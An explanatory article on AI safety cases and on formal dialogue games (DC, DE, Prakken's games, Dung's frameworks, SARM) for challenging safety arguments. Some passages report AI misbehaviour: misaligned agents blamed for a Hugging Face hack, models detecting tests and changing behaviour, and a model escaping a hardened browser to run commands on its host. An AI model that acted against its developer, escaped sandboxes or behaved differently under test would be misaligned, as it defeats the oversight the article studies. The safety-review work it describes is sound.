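# Dialogue games for reviewing safety arguments about AI systems

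## Safety arguments and the need for a challenger

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and in the past few years researchers and AI developers have begun trying to write them for AI systems. A dialogue game is a set of rules for testing such an argument. The proposer puts forward the argument and must defend it, and the challenger questions it. The rules set which moves each party may make and what each move commits that party to, so that every claim ends up supported, withdrawn or visibly unresolved. In a safety review, the developer is usually the proposer and the reviewer is the challenger.

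*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three industrial disasters, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. A safety case argues that a system's risks are acceptable, not that nothing can go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Each safety case applies only to a particular context, so a model that customers reach only through a monitored service would need a different case from the same model offered as a free download.

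### A small argument and two ways to draw it

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this pump cannot deliver a double dose". Evidence is anything the author can offer to support a claim, such as a test result, an analysis or an inspection record. An argument is a connected series of claims that leads from the evidence to one overall claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing template for arguing that an AI system will not help people commit cyberattacks. The top claim and the two sub-claims below are lightly reworded from the paper. The evidence and the assumption are made up for illustration.

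- **C1.** Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **C2.** The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
    - **E1.** With the safeguards switched off, the system failed all 40 simulated intrusions that testers gave it.
  - **C3.** The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    - **E2.** Five security specialists spent two weeks trying to draw a new kind of attack out of the system and got none.
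  - **A1 (assumption).** The testers got the system to perform about as well as any realistic attacker could.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, contains a claim, such as C1, C2 or C3. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it; here it might read "consider conventional attacks, then novel ones". A context element clarifies terms, such as which version of the system C1 is about and how much risk counts as unacceptable. A justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy.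 An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. An arrow with a solid head leads from a claim to what supports it, and one with a hollow head leads to context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, either directly or through other claims. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has left unfinished. A casual reader can miss that drawing C2 and C3 under C1 asserts that if both are true, they are sufficient to establish C1.

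Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), the second notation in common use, has three main elements. Claims and evidence correspond to GSN's goals and solutions. The third element, the argument node, sits between a claim and its support and contains the reason why the support is enough, whereas GSN allows an author to leave out the strategy and connect one goal directly to another. Barrett and colleagues use CAE as part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves.

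Neither notation ensures that an argument is sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that GSN only documents what an author asserts. A tidy diagram can present a bad argument, but it gives readers something specific to object to.

### What makes an assertion unsupported

A finer set of parts makes it easier to say exactly what is wrong with a weak argument. Hawkins, like most writers on safety cases, uses the parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. The table applies them to the step from E1 to C2.

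| Part | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The system would not make conventional attackers more effective (C2) |
| Data | The facts offered in support | It failed all 40 simulated intrusions (E1) |
| Warrant | The reason why the data bear on the claim | A system that fails these tasks has nothing useful to offer a real attacker |
| Backing | The grounds for believing the warrant | A trial in which systems with similar scores gave professional testers no measurable help |
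| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim might be false | Attackers may connect the system to better tools than the testers had |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "Very probably" |

An unsupported assertion is a claim that an author presents as established although the data are missing, the warrant is missing, or the warrant does not support the claim. If the author removed E2 but kept C3, C3 would have no data. If the author reported E1 and concluded C2 without giving a reason to think that the 40 tasks resemble real intrusions, the warrant would be missing.

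An inadequate warrant is harder to spot than a missing one, because the argument does offer a reason for moving from the evidence to the claim. The 40 failures may well show that the system cannot carry out an intrusion by itself. But C2 also covers a skilled attacker who does the hard steps personally and gives the system the tedious ones, and E1 contains no evidence about that case.

The same fault can occur at the top of the argument. C2 concerns human attackers using conventional methods, and C3 concerns novel methods. Neither covers a system that carries out a conventional attack with no human attacker behind it. This is a realistic case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among incidents caused by misaligned OpenAI agents, meaning agents that acted against their developer's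 intentions. Barrett and colleagues confine their case to misuse by people, so the gap does not damage their analysis. But an author who borrowed the wording of C1 for a general safety case would have an unsupported claim at the top, even with every box below it filled in.

A1 has no support either, but it differs from an unsupported assertion because the author has marked it as unsupported, so a reader can ask about it. A1 could still be false. If the testers got poor performance out of the system, E1 and E2 are both much weaker.

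A reader who wants to attack the argument has two ways to do it, which Hawkins separates with care. A rebutting challenge is a reason to think the claim false: a log from some other test, say, in which the system did complete an intrusion. An undercutting challenge leaves the claim alone and attacks its connection with the support. Suppose the software that ran the 40 tests crashed halfway through each one. C2 might still be true, but E1 no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. (Safety engineers call a specific doubt of either sort a defeater.)

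### Why AI systems are hard to argue about

There are three main kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument, like the one above, is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm. A safeguards argument, which Barrett and colleagues call a control argument, is that even if the system has the capability, measures around it will prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that even if the system has the capability, it would not use it harmfully.

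Inability arguments are the simplest safety arguments and the first to stop holding. The UK government's institute for AI safety research, AISI, first set out its plans for work on safety cases before February 2025. It judged then that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the capabilities those risks required. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post on how the company manages risk from training to deployment, was describing layers of protection. During training, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The post adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

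All three kinds have the same problem with evidence. The claim covers whatever the system could do in the stated setting, but a test samples only what it did on some occasions. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer on problems that are too rare to turn up in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, if a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a developer who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). Over a million uses after release, the same failure would occur about 100 times.

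Even that calculation overstates what the tests show, because it assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether models detect tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. If a model does adjust its behaviour, more tests of the same kind will not help, because they will all have the same flaw.

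Another difficulty is that nobody has a reliable list of the hazards a general-purpose AI system poses. Hawkins works through a safety case for an insulin infusion pump whose hazard log has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The first layer of the argument needs only one claim for each hazard, because people know fairly well what an insulin pump can do to a patient. For a general-purpose AI system, showing that every listed hazard has been dealt with gives much weaker support for a claim of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, similarly calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

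There is also no agreed level of rigour at which to stop. Barrett and colleagues observe that standards for car electronics and aircraft software prescribe how much rigour a given level of risk demands, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves. They also tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% in each component. If each had stood at 95%, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the whole would have been about 70%. In a plain chain of claims, one weakly supported step can greatly reduce confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues note that several different lines of support for a single claim could raise confidence.

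### The use of safety cases in late 2026

At least one leading developer has made safety cases part of its process, but their place in law is much less settled. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases", and by 18 November it was listing safety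 cases among the new processes it had introduced. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that regulators as well as companies use safety cases, and AISI has planned research that sketches them for models more advanced than existing ones. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, their text leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

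### The author's bias and the second party

The discussion so far assumes that someone looks for the missing data and the short warrants. The author is the obvious candidate because they know the system best, but confirmation bias makes them badly placed to do it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for a conclusion one has already reached and to pass over evidence against it. A safety case invites this bias because its conclusion is set before the work begins, and even an honest author can fall into it. Suppose the author tests C2 by running the 40 intrusion tests. If the system fails them all, the author adds the result to the case as E1. If it succeeds at three, the author checks whether those three tasks were realistic, finds that one was badly set up, and perhaps drops it. Each check is reasonable on its own, but the author makes these checks only when the result is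 unwelcome.

Hawkins bases his account of the problem on an inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 and on published criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. These sources are good evidence that the failure occurs and can matter a great deal, but they don't show how common it is. He adds that the bias gets worse when a company writes the safety case after building the system, because by then it is under pressure to show that the system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same worry about AI, warning that framing the task as "building an argument for safety" rewards motivated reasoning over objective assessment of risk.

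One remedy is to have authors challenge their own arguments. In Hawkins's method, the author adds a single layer of claims, looks for reasons why that layer might be wrong, and deals with them before moving down to the next. This takes little effort and catches errors while the design can still change. But the person looking for errors is still the one with the bias, so Hawkins includes an independent review as a later stage.

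Barrett and colleagues go further and consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems. They want challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. This idea is appealing because it does not require a neutral person. A challenger who succeeds by finding a fault will be as biased as the author, but in the opposite direction, and will scrutinize E1 the way the author scrutinized the three successes. However, a biased challenger may also press objections that are trivial or that no evidence could meet.

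OpenAI's guidelines already contain a version of this role. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case is complete, another employee writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The team responsible for the training run has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The dissenter still works for the company, which is one reason Barrett and colleagues ask for outsiders as well. And although the team has to respond, it could reply to every point in the dissent without supplying the missing warrant. To prevent that, the two sides need rules about who must support which statement and what happens to a claim when it isn't supported.

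## How a formal dialogue game works

The rules of a formal dialogue game define which moves are legal, and they are exact enough for a computer to enforce. Like the rules of chess, they don't include advice on how to play well. Medieval logicians studied such rules, and *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces the modern work to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971.

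### The parts of a game

*Computer-assisted safety argument review*, a paper on using dialogue games to check safety arguments, lists five parts, drawing on Hamblin and on the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe:

- a set of move types, such as claiming something or asking for a reason;
- dialogue rules, which determine when a player may make each move;
- a commitment store for each player;
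- commitment rules, which determine how each move changes the stores;
- rules for winning and losing, which some games leave out.

Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, also has separate rules for starting and ending the dialogue.

The commitment store, which comes from Hamblin, is a public record of what a player has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. It may differ from what the player believes. In Prakken's example, a defendant who maintains his innocence in court is committed to it even though he knows he is guilty. So a challenger only has to show that a developer made a claim and has not supported it, not that the developer is insincere.

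The store is also finite. In *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, Woods and Walton (1978) considered treating a player as committed to everything that follows from the player's beliefs, but rejected this for Hamblin's game. A player can therefore be committed to two statements but not to their obvious consequence, until someone points it out.

The store allows a game to make the burden of proof a rule. In many games, a player who has asserted P and is asked "Why P?" must give a reason for P or withdraw it. Prakken cautions that this is only loosely an obligation. Some games let a player ignore an irrelevant challenge or postpone the answer, and some let a player object that the burden lies with the challenger. Walton and Krabbe attach the burden to assertions but not to concessions, so a challenger who grants for the sake of argument that the testers were competent does not have to defend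 that claim.

Games also differ in who decides the result. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the players decide it themselves. The proposer wins when the challenger concedes the main claim, and the challenger wins when the proposer retracts it. In conflict resolution, a third party can rule against a player who has conceded nothing, as when a court convicts a defendant who still says he is innocent. OpenAI's procedure is conflict resolution in this sense, because a senior leader can veto a training run even if the team behind the run thinks they have answered the dissent.

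### Why a review mixes two kinds of dialogue

Walton and Krabbe sort dialogues into six types by what the participants know at the start and what they want. The last column gives invented remarks to show how each type might come up in a safety review.

| Type | Aim | A remark that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One participant gets answers from another who presumably has them | "Which version of the system did you test?" |
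| Inquiry | Participants look together for an answer that none of them has | "Could a system like this invent a new kind of attack?" |
| Persuasion | One participant tries to get another to accept a statement | "These results show that the system wouldn't help attackers." |
| Negotiation | Participants with competing interests divide something limited | "We'll run ten more tests if you drop your objection." |
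| Deliberation | Participants decide together what to do | "Should we delay the release?" |
| Eristic | Participants air grievances, sometimes instead of fighting | "Your team never listens to us." |

A safety review is mainly persuasion. The proposer wants the challenger to accept the top claim, and the challenger may want the proposer to accept that the argument has a flaw. But a challenger can't attack an argument without understanding it, so the review must also include some information-seeking. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* requires any game used in reviews to support both. It examines five existing games, finds drawbacks in each, and proposes a new one, the Safety Argument Review Model.

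Participants need to know whether a question seeks information or is part of a persuasion dialogue, because only persuasion creates a burden of proof. "Which version did you test?" asks for information, and an answer settles it. "Why would a system that fails these tests be useless to a real attacker?" challenges a claim, which the developer must then support with a reason or withdraw. If the developer treats that challenge as a request for information, a description of the tests will look like a full reply even though the warrant is still missing. Mistaking a request for information for a challenge is less serious, because it only makes an unclear claim look contested.

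One type of dialogue can also turn into another. Prakken notes that information-seeking becomes persuasion when the participants start to disagree about whether a source is credible. The negotiating remark in the table shows a worse change, because it would remove the objection without anyone answering it.

### Mackenzie's DC

Mackenzie introduced the game DC in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979) to study begging the question, the fallacy of using the disputed claim as one of the reasons for it. DC has five types of move. The table gives their effects in a version amended by David Moore and set out in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003).

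| Move | Speaker's store | Hearer's store |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: "P" | Gains P | Gains P |
| Statement "P" in answer to "Why Q?" | Gains P and "if P then Q" | Gains P and "if P then Q" |
| Withdrawal: "No commitment to P" | Loses P | No change |
| Question: "Is it the case that P?" | No change | No change |
| Challenge: "Why P?" | Loses P, gains "Why P?" | Gains P |
| Resolution demand: "Resolve whether P" | No change | No change |

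A statement goes into both players' commitment stores because Mackenzie treats silence as consent, so a hearer who disagrees has to say so.

Players take turns making one move each. A player who is asked about P may answer only P, "not P" or "no commitment to P". When one player asks "Why P?", the other must withdraw P, offer a statement that the challenger isn't currently challenging, or make a resolution demand.

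Players use a resolution demand to hold each other to the consequences of what they have accepted. Suppose the challenger has accepted that the testers were as skilled as any realistic attacker, and that if they were, assumption A1 from the cyber argument holds. If the challenger now asks "Why A1?", the proposer can demand a resolution, and the challenger must either give up one of those two commitments or affirm A1. The rule covers only immediate consequences, because Mackenzie wanted a game for players with limited powers of reasoning. If a player is committed to p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", the other player can demand a resolution about q but not yet about r.

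Two claims illustrate how DC prevents circular arguments. C2 is the claim that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective, and R is the claim that the 40 intrusion tests were a fair sample of what such attackers do.

| Turn | Move | Proposer's store | Challenger's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer: "C2" | C2 | C2 |
| 2 | Challenger: "Why C2?" | C2 | Why C2? |
| 3 | Proposer: "R" | C2; R; if R then C2 | Why C2?; R; if R then C2 |
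| 4 | Challenger: "Why R?" | C2; R; if R then C2 | Why C2?; Why R?; if R then C2 |
| 5 | Proposer: "C2" | Illegal move | Illegal move |

At turn 5 the proposer argues that the tests must have been fair because the system is harmless and failed them all. "Why C2?" is still in the challenger's store, so the proposer cannot use C2 as a reason. Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng set out the same rule formally in *Interacting with Knowledge Based Systems Through Dialogue Games*. A referee can apply the rule by checking the stores, without understanding cyberattacks.

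The rule catches some legitimate moves and misses some fallacious ones. Yuan and colleagues wrote two programs, Simon and Chris, which argued about capital punishment under DC. The programs picked their moves at random, and a third program refereed. The researchers judged that 19 of the 258 moves the referee allowed were fallacious and that 24 of its 35 interventions were inappropriate.

In one case, Simon challenged a statement, Chris gave a reason for it, and on the researchers' reading Simon did not pursue the challenge further. When Chris later used the statement as a premise, the referee blocked him because the old challenge was still in Simon's store. In another case, Chris supported a minor claim by citing his own main thesis. DC's rules allowed this circular argument because Simon had never formally challenged the thesis.

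The programs played at random, so these counts don't show how often people would encounter the two faults. But both would matter in a safety review. The wrongful ban would stop a developer from building on a claim that had already survived a challenge. The missed circle would let a developer use the top claim to support the claims beneath it, if the challenger had questioned only those lower claims.

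Treating silence as consent also caused problems. When Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable and Chris replied that it was not, Chris's store contained both statements, and Simon could accuse him of contradicting himself. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed DE, a revised game that keeps each player's assertions and concessions on separate lists. Asserting something removes its opposite from the speaker's concessions, and a player may challenge only what the other player has asserted.

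DE also has a new test for circular arguments. A reason is acceptable if the challenger is already committed to it, if it follows immediately from the challenger's commitments, or if it has never been in the challenger's store before. At turn 5 above, C2 meets none of these conditions. In 146 moves under DE, the researchers found no question-begging and no wrongly banned moves, although a player could still be falsely accused of contradiction.

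In both games, one player can keep giving new reasons and the challenger can keep asking "why". Prakken observes that there is generally no proof that a dialogue will end unless the players must draw their premises from a fixed set. A safety review needs agreed stopping points, such as test results that both sides accept or statements that the author has marked as assumptions.

DC has no winner either. Its rules cover how players answer questions and challenges, but otherwise players can exchange unrelated claims for as long as they like, and the transcript need not show which objections are unanswered.

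### Prakken's reply tree

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a game in which every move after the opening one replies to a particular earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim P | Why P? | Concede P |
| Why P? | P since Q | Retract P |
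| P since Q | Why Q?; a counterargument | Concede Q; concede P |
| Concede P, or retract P | None | None |

A counterargument can either rebut P or undercut the step from Q to P. No move lets a player simply ask for information, a gap that Yuan and colleagues noticed in an earlier version of the game. A reviewer who doesn't know which version of a system the developer tested would have to find out another way.

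The replies form a tree, with the opening claim at the root. At any point in the dialogue, each claim, "why" or argument in the tree is either "in" or "out". It is in if nobody has attacked it or if every attack on it is out, and otherwise it is out. The exception is a move that the other player has surrendered to, which is in regardless of what else has happened. Surrendering to an argument means conceding its conclusion, since a player who concedes only a premise can go on attacking. The proposer is ahead whenever the opening claim is in.

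Prakken's example is a conversation between Paul and Olga about Paul's car.

| Move | Replies to | Paul's opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe. | | In |
| 2. Olga asks why. | 1 | Out |
| 3. Paul says that it is safe since it has an airbag. | 2 | In |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag. | 3 | In |
| 5. Olga argues that it isn't safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. | 3 | Out |
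| 6. Paul concedes that newspapers have reported this. | 5 | Out |
| 7. Paul argues that the reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable about technology. | 5 | In |
| 8. Olga argues that the car still isn't safe, since its top speed is very high. | 3 | Out |

We can work out the last row by starting from the newest move and going back up the tree. Nobody has attacked move 8, so it is in. It attacks move 3, so move 3 is out. Move 3 was Paul's only answer to move 2, so Olga's "why" is in again and the opening claim is out. Move 7 still defeats the argument from the newspapers, but that no longer helps Paul. If the game stops here, he loses. In the version in Prakken's review, he retracts the claim.

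DC could not represent the end of this conversation properly. Olga's last move attacks an argument that she had already attacked in another way, and DC cannot mark this as a fresh attack on the same target. DC would also have to treat Paul's point about newspapers as a denial of an unstated premise, roughly "if newspapers report exploding airbags, then the car isn't safe".

Whoever wins, the final commitment stores can show a reader who missed the conversation what to check next. Both players are committed to the claims that the car has an airbag and that the newspaper reports exist. They disagree about whether newspapers are reliable, and Paul has not yet replied to the point about speed.

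In the first row of the table, Paul's claim is "in" before he has given any reason for it. "In" means only that no objection currently stands against the claim, and the burden of proof has no effect until someone asks for a reason. This should worry anyone who wants to use such a game for safety, because if the challenger is too lazy or short of time to ask, an unsupported claim will stay in for the rest of the game.

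On the other hand, asking a question takes almost no effort. After move 7, Olga could have changed the status of Paul's claim to "out" just by asking "Why are newspapers unreliable?" Giving reasons is usually harder than requesting them, so a challenger who wanted to delay a release could keep the developer busy indefinitely. Prakken describes two stricter versions of the game that allow only moves that bear on the opening claim. These would exclude digressions but still allow a long series of relevant questions.

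### Dung's frameworks and the grounded game

Paul and Olga think of their arguments as they go along. Abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a method for working out which arguments to accept when all of them are given at the start. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) defines a framework as a pair (Arg, R), where Arg is a set of arguments and R is a list of which arguments attack which. The content of the arguments is not part of the theory.

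Here is a framework with three arguments, based on the intrusion tests.

- **A.** The system would not help conventional attackers, since it failed all 40 tests.
- **B.** The failures are no evidence of that, since the testing software crashed partway through each test.
- **C.** The crashes don't matter, since the logs show that the system had already given up each time.

B attacks A, and C attacks B, so R = {(B, A), (C, B)}.

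A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so C defends A. The grounded extension is the most cautious reasonable set of arguments to accept. In a finite framework, one can find it by first accepting every argument that has no attackers. One then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Here, one accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

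(Bistarelli and colleagues give the formal definition. A set is complete if none of its members attack each other, it defends all of its members, and it contains every argument that it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.)

Two players can reach the same answer by playing the grounded game. The proponent starts with the argument in question. The players then take turns, and each must attack the argument that the other has just played. In the usual form of the game, only the opponent may repeat an argument. A player who has no legal move loses. In the example, the proponent plays A, the opponent plays B, and the proponent plays C. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent has no legal move and the proponent wins.

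The ban on repetition matters when two arguments attack each other. Suppose C is instead the claim, based on the developer's logs, that there were no crashes, while B rests on an outside tester's report that there were. B and C now attack each other. The proponent plays A, the opponent plays B, the proponent plays C, and the opponent plays B again. The proponent's only possible reply is C, which the proponent may not repeat, so the opponent wins. The grounded extension of this framework is empty, because it is built up from unattacked arguments and every argument here has an attacker.

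This favors the challenger in a deadlock. If the logs and the report are equally credible, the grounded game establishes neither the developer's claim nor its opposite. Dung's theory also has more permissive standards. Under one of them, the preferred semantics, {A, C} and {B} are both acceptable positions, so a developer could say that A is at least defensible. The grounded standard seems better for a claim that a system is safe enough to release, because it puts the burden of proof on the party who wants to release it.

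Winning once does not prove that an argument belongs to the grounded extension, because the opponent may have played badly. For example, the original framework could also include an argument D, that the tests used an older version of the system, which attacks A and which nothing attacks. An opponent who chose B would still lose to C, but one who chose D would win at once. To prove that an argument belongs, the proponent needs a winning strategy, which is a plan with a successful reply to every attack the opponent could make at every turn. One can draw it as a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice and in which every branch ends with a move by the proponent. If such a tree exists, the argument is in the grounded extension. The original three-argument game has only one line of play, so a single win shows that the proponent has a winning strategy for A, but no such strategy exists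 once D is added.

### What winning proves

*Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) points out that the proponent and opponent in the grounded game are only metaphors for a calculation, whereas dialogue systems are meant for genuine agents who disagree. A winning strategy in the grounded game shows something about a fixed set of arguments, while Olga's win over Paul in a dialogue reflects what the two of them happened to say.

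Prakken shows that a game's outcome can be connected to the underlying logic. As the players talk, they build a structure of arguments and counterarguments, and he investigates when the opening claim's status in the game matches the status the logic assigns it, given that structure. His review describes similar work by other researchers, some of which relates the outcome to the players' beliefs. For one game, Parsons and McBurney proved that if both players end up committed to the claim, their combined beliefs support it. For another game, Parsons and colleagues showed that players sometimes both end up committed to a claim that their combined beliefs don't support.

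All of these results relate the outcome to what the players said or believed, not to the facts. A win shows that a claim survives the arguments available to the players, which is weaker than showing that the claim is true. For example, A could drop out of the grounded extension when someone discovers D, even though nothing about the AI system has changed. Losing doesn't show that a claim is false either, since Paul could lose the game even if his car is safe.

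A win would mean more if the players went through every argument instead of the few that occurred to them. People often miss objections that follow from what they have already said. Prakken defines the closure of a set of arguments as all the arguments that one can construct from their premises. A program that searched the closure might find an objection that the challenger had overlooked, and the result would then no longer depend on which player was cleverer or less tired.

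But exhaustive play covers only the premises that the players have. If neither player knows that the tests used an older version of the system, D is not in the closure and no search will produce it. The problem is worse if the developer knows and the challenger doesn't. The players may also share a mistaken belief. If both wrongly accept A1, the assumption that the testers got the system to perform about as well as any realistic attacker could, neither has a reason to attack it, and every argument that rests on it will survive. The challenger could ask "why" about every premise, including the ones that seem obvious, and would find some real gaps. Still, the questions have to stop somewhere, and the statements that both players accept at that point may be false.

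Suppose the developer has run 1,000 independent tests without seeing the failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and claims that the system never fails. An exhaustive challenger would object that 1,000 tests can easily miss a rare fault. The developer would have to retreat to a weaker claim, such as "it fails less than once in 300 runs", which 1,000 clean tests support with more than 95% confidence. The new claim is better, and in this case true. But the fault is still there, and even exhaustive play could not reveal it from 1,000 clean tests.

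## Dialogue games built for safety and security review

DC, DE and Prakken's games suit disputes on any subject, from capital punishment to airbags. Tangming Yuan, Tim Kelly and Tianhua Xu wanted a game for one job, in which an engineer defends a GSN diagram and an assessor tries to find fault with it. Yuan and Kelly (2012), in *Argument-based approach to computer system safety engineering*, had already proposed a dialogue model for such reviews. The Safety Argument Review Model (SARM) followed in 2015, in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*. Its designers set six requirements:

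- The game must support persuasion.
- It must support information-seeking.
- It must be asymmetric, with different moves for each side, because the proposer builds and defends the argument while the reviewer only criticises it.
- It must give both sides enough room to express claims, evidence and worries of varying length and complexity.
- It must help people find and remove fallacies and common errors.
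- It must be easy to use, so that engineers can start without long training.

Most of SARM's moves come from DC and DE. Those games allow only yes–no questions, so the designers added open questions from a third game, by Ravenscroft and Pilkington. Because the older games' rules are complex, the designers had software enforce them, so players don't have to learn them first.

### One store, one record and three phases

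SARM has a single commitment store, which belongs to the proposer. The store is the safety argument, meaning every claim, item of evidence and link that the proposer is currently committed to. It starts empty, and only the proposer may add to it or remove from it.

A separate record, which the designers call the review model, holds the exchanges between the two sides. Only the reviewer can open an exchange, by objecting to or asking about part of the argument. Both sides can then add moves to the end of it. Someone who joins late can read the store to learn what the developer claims now, and the review model to learn which objections changed those claims.

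Play has three phases. In the initiation phase, the proposer builds the argument. In the review phase, the reviewer raises objections and queries. In the revision phase, the proposer answers them and changes the argument where necessary. Review and revision then alternate until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proposer withdraws it. The two sides may agree on a maximum number of rounds. A player can make any number of moves per turn, whereas DC allows only one.

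Before ending a turn, the proposer must reply to every open item in the record and connect the argument into a single diagram in which each path ends in at least one item of evidence. A developer therefore can't ignore an awkward objection or submit a diagram that ends in an unsupported claim. Replies must be of a legal type, but the rules don't require either the replies or the evidence to be good. The reviewer judges their quality in the next round.

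### The moves

The proposer builds the argument from the six GSN elements and the two kinds of link. Each element's type determines how the reviewer may respond to it.

| Part of the argument | Counter-argument | Challenge ("Why?") | Question, query or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy, evidence, or a link of either kind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context, assumption or justification | No | No | Yes |

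The reviewer has six moves, and each has its own list of legal replies. P is the statement under discussion.

| Reviewer's move | Proposer's legal replies |
|---|---|
| Counter-argument: "I argue that Q" | Withdraw P; defend P with a claim or a justification |
| Resolution demand: "Please resolve P and Q" | Withdraw P; withdraw Q; make a claim that justifies the inconsistency |
| Challenge: "Why P?" | Give a justification; make a supporting claim; withdraw P |
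| Question: "Is it the case that P?" | Claim P; claim "not P"; withdraw P |
| Query: "Please clarify…" | Give a claim, a context element or an assumption |
| Comment: "I issue a comment Q" | Add an element of any type; comment in return |

A resolution demand can target any two or more elements in the store that seem to conflict, including assumptions. It is broader than the move of the same name in DC, which covers only immediate consequences.

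The proposer may withdraw elements only in the revision phase. "I withdraw P", "I am not sure if P" and "I do not know about P" all count as withdrawals, and each removes P and its links from the store. The store therefore doesn't show whether the proposer now thinks P is false or merely can't support it, although the record may still contain the wording.

### The cyber inability template

The cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues analysed comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It suits a worked dialogue because it spells out steps that developers usually leave implicit when they cite capability tests. The argument no longer fits the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to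 Astra* (2026), a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. In one expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. Nobody could honestly make an inability argument for Astra, so the template serves here only as an example of the argument's form.

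The template connects the top claim to test results in three stages. The developer first picks risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In one, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer should cover at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be of high concern in the others.

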